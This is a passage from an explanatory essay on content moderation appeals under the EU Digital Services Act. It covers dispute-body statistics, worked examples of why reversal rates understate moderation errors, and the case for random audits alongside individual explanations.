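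Few people take a dispute out of court. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform, but most of those losses may reflect missing evidence rather than moderation errors. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland, separates decisions made after examining the case from default decisions. When a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default.

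| What was counted | Period | Number | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to platforms, European Commission | From the start of the DSA to early 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, Maynard | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Out-of-court decisions, Maynard | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| All decisions by Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
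| Its decisions after reviewing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

The centre made 7,378 of its decisions by default, so the 88% mainly measures how often platforms failed to send the content. The 59% is better evidence of mistakes, but it covers only appealed cases in which the platform cooperated. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a rate of 74% for cases the centre could review from October 2025 to September 2026. The two periods overlap by six months, and the mix of cases may have changed, so the rise does not show that moderation got worse.

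The more relevant figure for the woman is how often the centre disagreed with platforms that had removed posts as hate speech, which was in 45% of cases (35 of 77). When platforms had left up posts that users had reported as hate speech, the centre disagreed in 70% of cases (1,006 of 1,433). The combined rate is a poor measure of whether platforms remove too much, because most of the cases it counts are complaints about posts left up.

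About two-thirds of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions on removed content were defaults, so she might well win without anyone reading her post. A default contains no finding on whether she condemned the slur, and gives the platform little reason to correct its classifier. People who lose their accounts fare worse. By the end of March 2026, the centre had reviewed the content and decided in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible requests about suspensions. It also reports that it requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google over the following reporting year and received two.

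Winning a dispute does not guarantee that the platform will act. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Berlin dispute body User Rights, report the outcomes of its 2025 cases in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The final outcome matched the body's recommendation in about 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases.

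Sullivan and colleagues, who have observed the system through an industry working group, blame the fees for rewarding quantity over quality. They cite a laboratory experiment in which outside dispute resolution made platforms' decisions more accurate, but users in that experiment paid a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the platform had to accept the result. A body that users choose and platforms pay may also have an incentive to favor users. Appeals Centre Europe overturned only about a third of the suspensions it could review, which is some evidence against such a bias. Charging users a fee would discourage weak cases, but few people would risk money to dispute a decision about a single post, such as one about a bus ride.

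*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, covers the same problems. It finds that the system works and is developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical links and good-faith cooperation. The study examines which decisions users can challenge, how platforms and dispute bodies exchange information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, who pays, and whether platforms carry out the decisions. It does not assess whether any platform has broken the law. Among these problems, missing content matters most for explanations, because a dispute body that never sees the post cannot test the platform's reason for removing it.

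### Why appeals miss most mistakes

Even a perfect appeals system corrects only the mistakes that people appeal. In an invented example, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a month, and 3% of the removals are wrong. Appeals come from 10% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed and 1% of those whose posts were rightly removed.

Of the 30,000 users with a good case, 3,000 appeal, as do 9,700 of the other 970,000, which makes 12,700 appeals in all. A perfect reviewer reverses the 3,000 and rejects the rest, for a reversal rate of 24%. The other 27,000 mistakes, nine-tenths of the total, remain because no one appealed them, so the number of restored posts greatly understates the problem. Reading the 24% as an error rate would overstate the platform's actual rate of 3% by a factor of eight.

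The reversal rate cannot reveal whether moderation is improving either. The first row of this table gives the original example, and the others change one assumption at a time:

| Wrong removals | Share of wrongly affected users who appeal | Appeals | Reversed | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10% | 12,700 | 3,000 (24%) | 27,000 |
| 60,000 | 10% | 15,400 | 6,000 (39%) | 54,000 |
| 30,000 | 20% | 15,700 | 6,000 (38%) | 24,000 |

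In the second row, the classifier has become twice as bad. In the third, it is unchanged, but more people with a good case appeal, perhaps because the platform now sends clearer notices. The two reversal rates are almost identical. A platform could also lower its reversal rate by writing vaguer notices, so that fewer people realised they had grounds to appeal.

### What a random audit measures

To estimate the error rate, the platform has to draw removals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have reviewers decide them again without seeing the original verdict. The same sample can supply most of what an auditor needs to check explanations. These results are invented:

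| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Reviewers judge 2,000 random removals | 60 wrong, or 3% (95% interval 2.3% to 3.8%) |
| Consistency | The classifier judges 500 of the posts ten times each | The verdict changes at least once for 35 posts, or 7% |
| Group differences | Reviewers judge 1,000 removals in each of two languages | 25 wrong in English, 125 in Arabic |
| Faithfulness of notices | Auditors compare 200 notices with the saved records, then change the facts cited and rerun the cases | The stated reason fails in 24 notices, or 12% |

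An overall error rate can hide serious differences between groups. If 95% of removals are in English and 5% in Arabic, the table's error rates of 2.5% and 12.5% average 3% overall. The original sample of 2,000 would contain only about 100 Arabic posts and perhaps 12 mistakes, too few to tell whether the true rate was nearer 7% or 20%. The auditor therefore needs a separate sample for each group she wants to compare.

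In a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), York and McSherry cite leaked Meta documents, according to which the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure presumably describes only the posts the systems acted on, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have left little Arabic on the platform. The post also cites a 2025 report that found errors and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hired few annotators who speak them. An audit could repeat the classifier's mistakes if its reviewers don't know the language or dialect.

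Reviewers' mistakes can substantially inflate the measured error rate. If they wrongly object to 2% of the correct removals in the sample, they will report about 99 errors instead of 60, and the measured error rate will be 4.9%. Having two people judge each post independently, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces this problem. The platform also needs a separate sample of posts it left up, because a classifier that removed almost nothing could have a very low error rate on removals.

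A housing agency can use the same method by having caseworkers use the original files to decide a random sample of applications again. The sample should include approvals, because nobody appeals those, and an audit of refusals alone cannot show whether the agency treats similar applicants alike.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to commission an independent audit every year. These audits and the companies' risk assessments measure companies against the risks the DSA lists. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that they do not address whether platforms keep users safe. Auditors can still disagree with the company that pays them. FTI Consulting, for example, rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

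The reports can also contain large numbers with no denominator. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, roughly 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. Without the total amount of synthetic content or a count of wrong labels, readers cannot tell whether 75.7 million is a good result.

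### Explanation or audit

If appeals miss most mistakes and audits can find them, regulators might do better to demand audits and worry less about individual explanations. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a similar argument in their GDPR paper *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information about automated decisions but lack the time and expertise to use it, so a right to an explanation can look like a remedy without being one. They saw more promise in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's impact before using it, and in certification and outside bodies that can act for many people at once.

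Language models strengthen their argument, because an organisation can now cheaply produce millions of detailed notices and cite them as proof of its openness without ever checking whether its decisions were right.

Relying on audits alone leaves individual mistakes uncorrected. The audit in the example finds 60 wrongly removed posts. If the platform restores only those, 29,940 people are still waiting, with no explanation to dispute and no one to appeal to. A low error rate does not help a family that an agency has wrongly refused a home. The family needs to know which facts counted against it, because often only the family knows that one of them is false. An auditor who reads the same false entry in the file may well approve the refusal.

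York and McSherry want companies to audit their automated systems regularly for bias, especially in less-resourced languages, in conflict zones and among marginalised groups. They also want users to be able to explain the context of a post, and human moderators to decide appeals promptly. The Santa Clara Principles, which they endorse, would allow automated removal only where there is "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. A platform cannot establish that confidence without something like a random audit.

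Their demand for human decisions on appeal appears to go further than Article 20. A rough calculation suggests that the number of complaints is manageable, though platforms may object that it is too large. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's figures, the work would take about 1.5 million hours. That would require roughly 1,700 full-time reviewers over six months, shared among some of the world's richest companies. At five minutes per complaint, it would require about 4,200. Finding people who know each language and giving them real authority would be harder than paying them.

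Audits and explanations also make each other more useful. Suppose 18 of the 60 mistakes in the sample are posts that quote a slur to condemn it. The auditor can estimate that the platform wrongly removed about 9,000 such posts that month, plausibly between 6,000 and 13,000. If the platform recorded the clause and the factual answers behind each removal, it can search for every post removed for a quoted slur, have people check them, and restore those that meet the exception. The woman would then get her post back even if she never appealed. If her post had instead met a rarer exception in the policy, the sample might contain no similar case, and the platform would then learn of the mistake only if she understood the notice well enough to complain.
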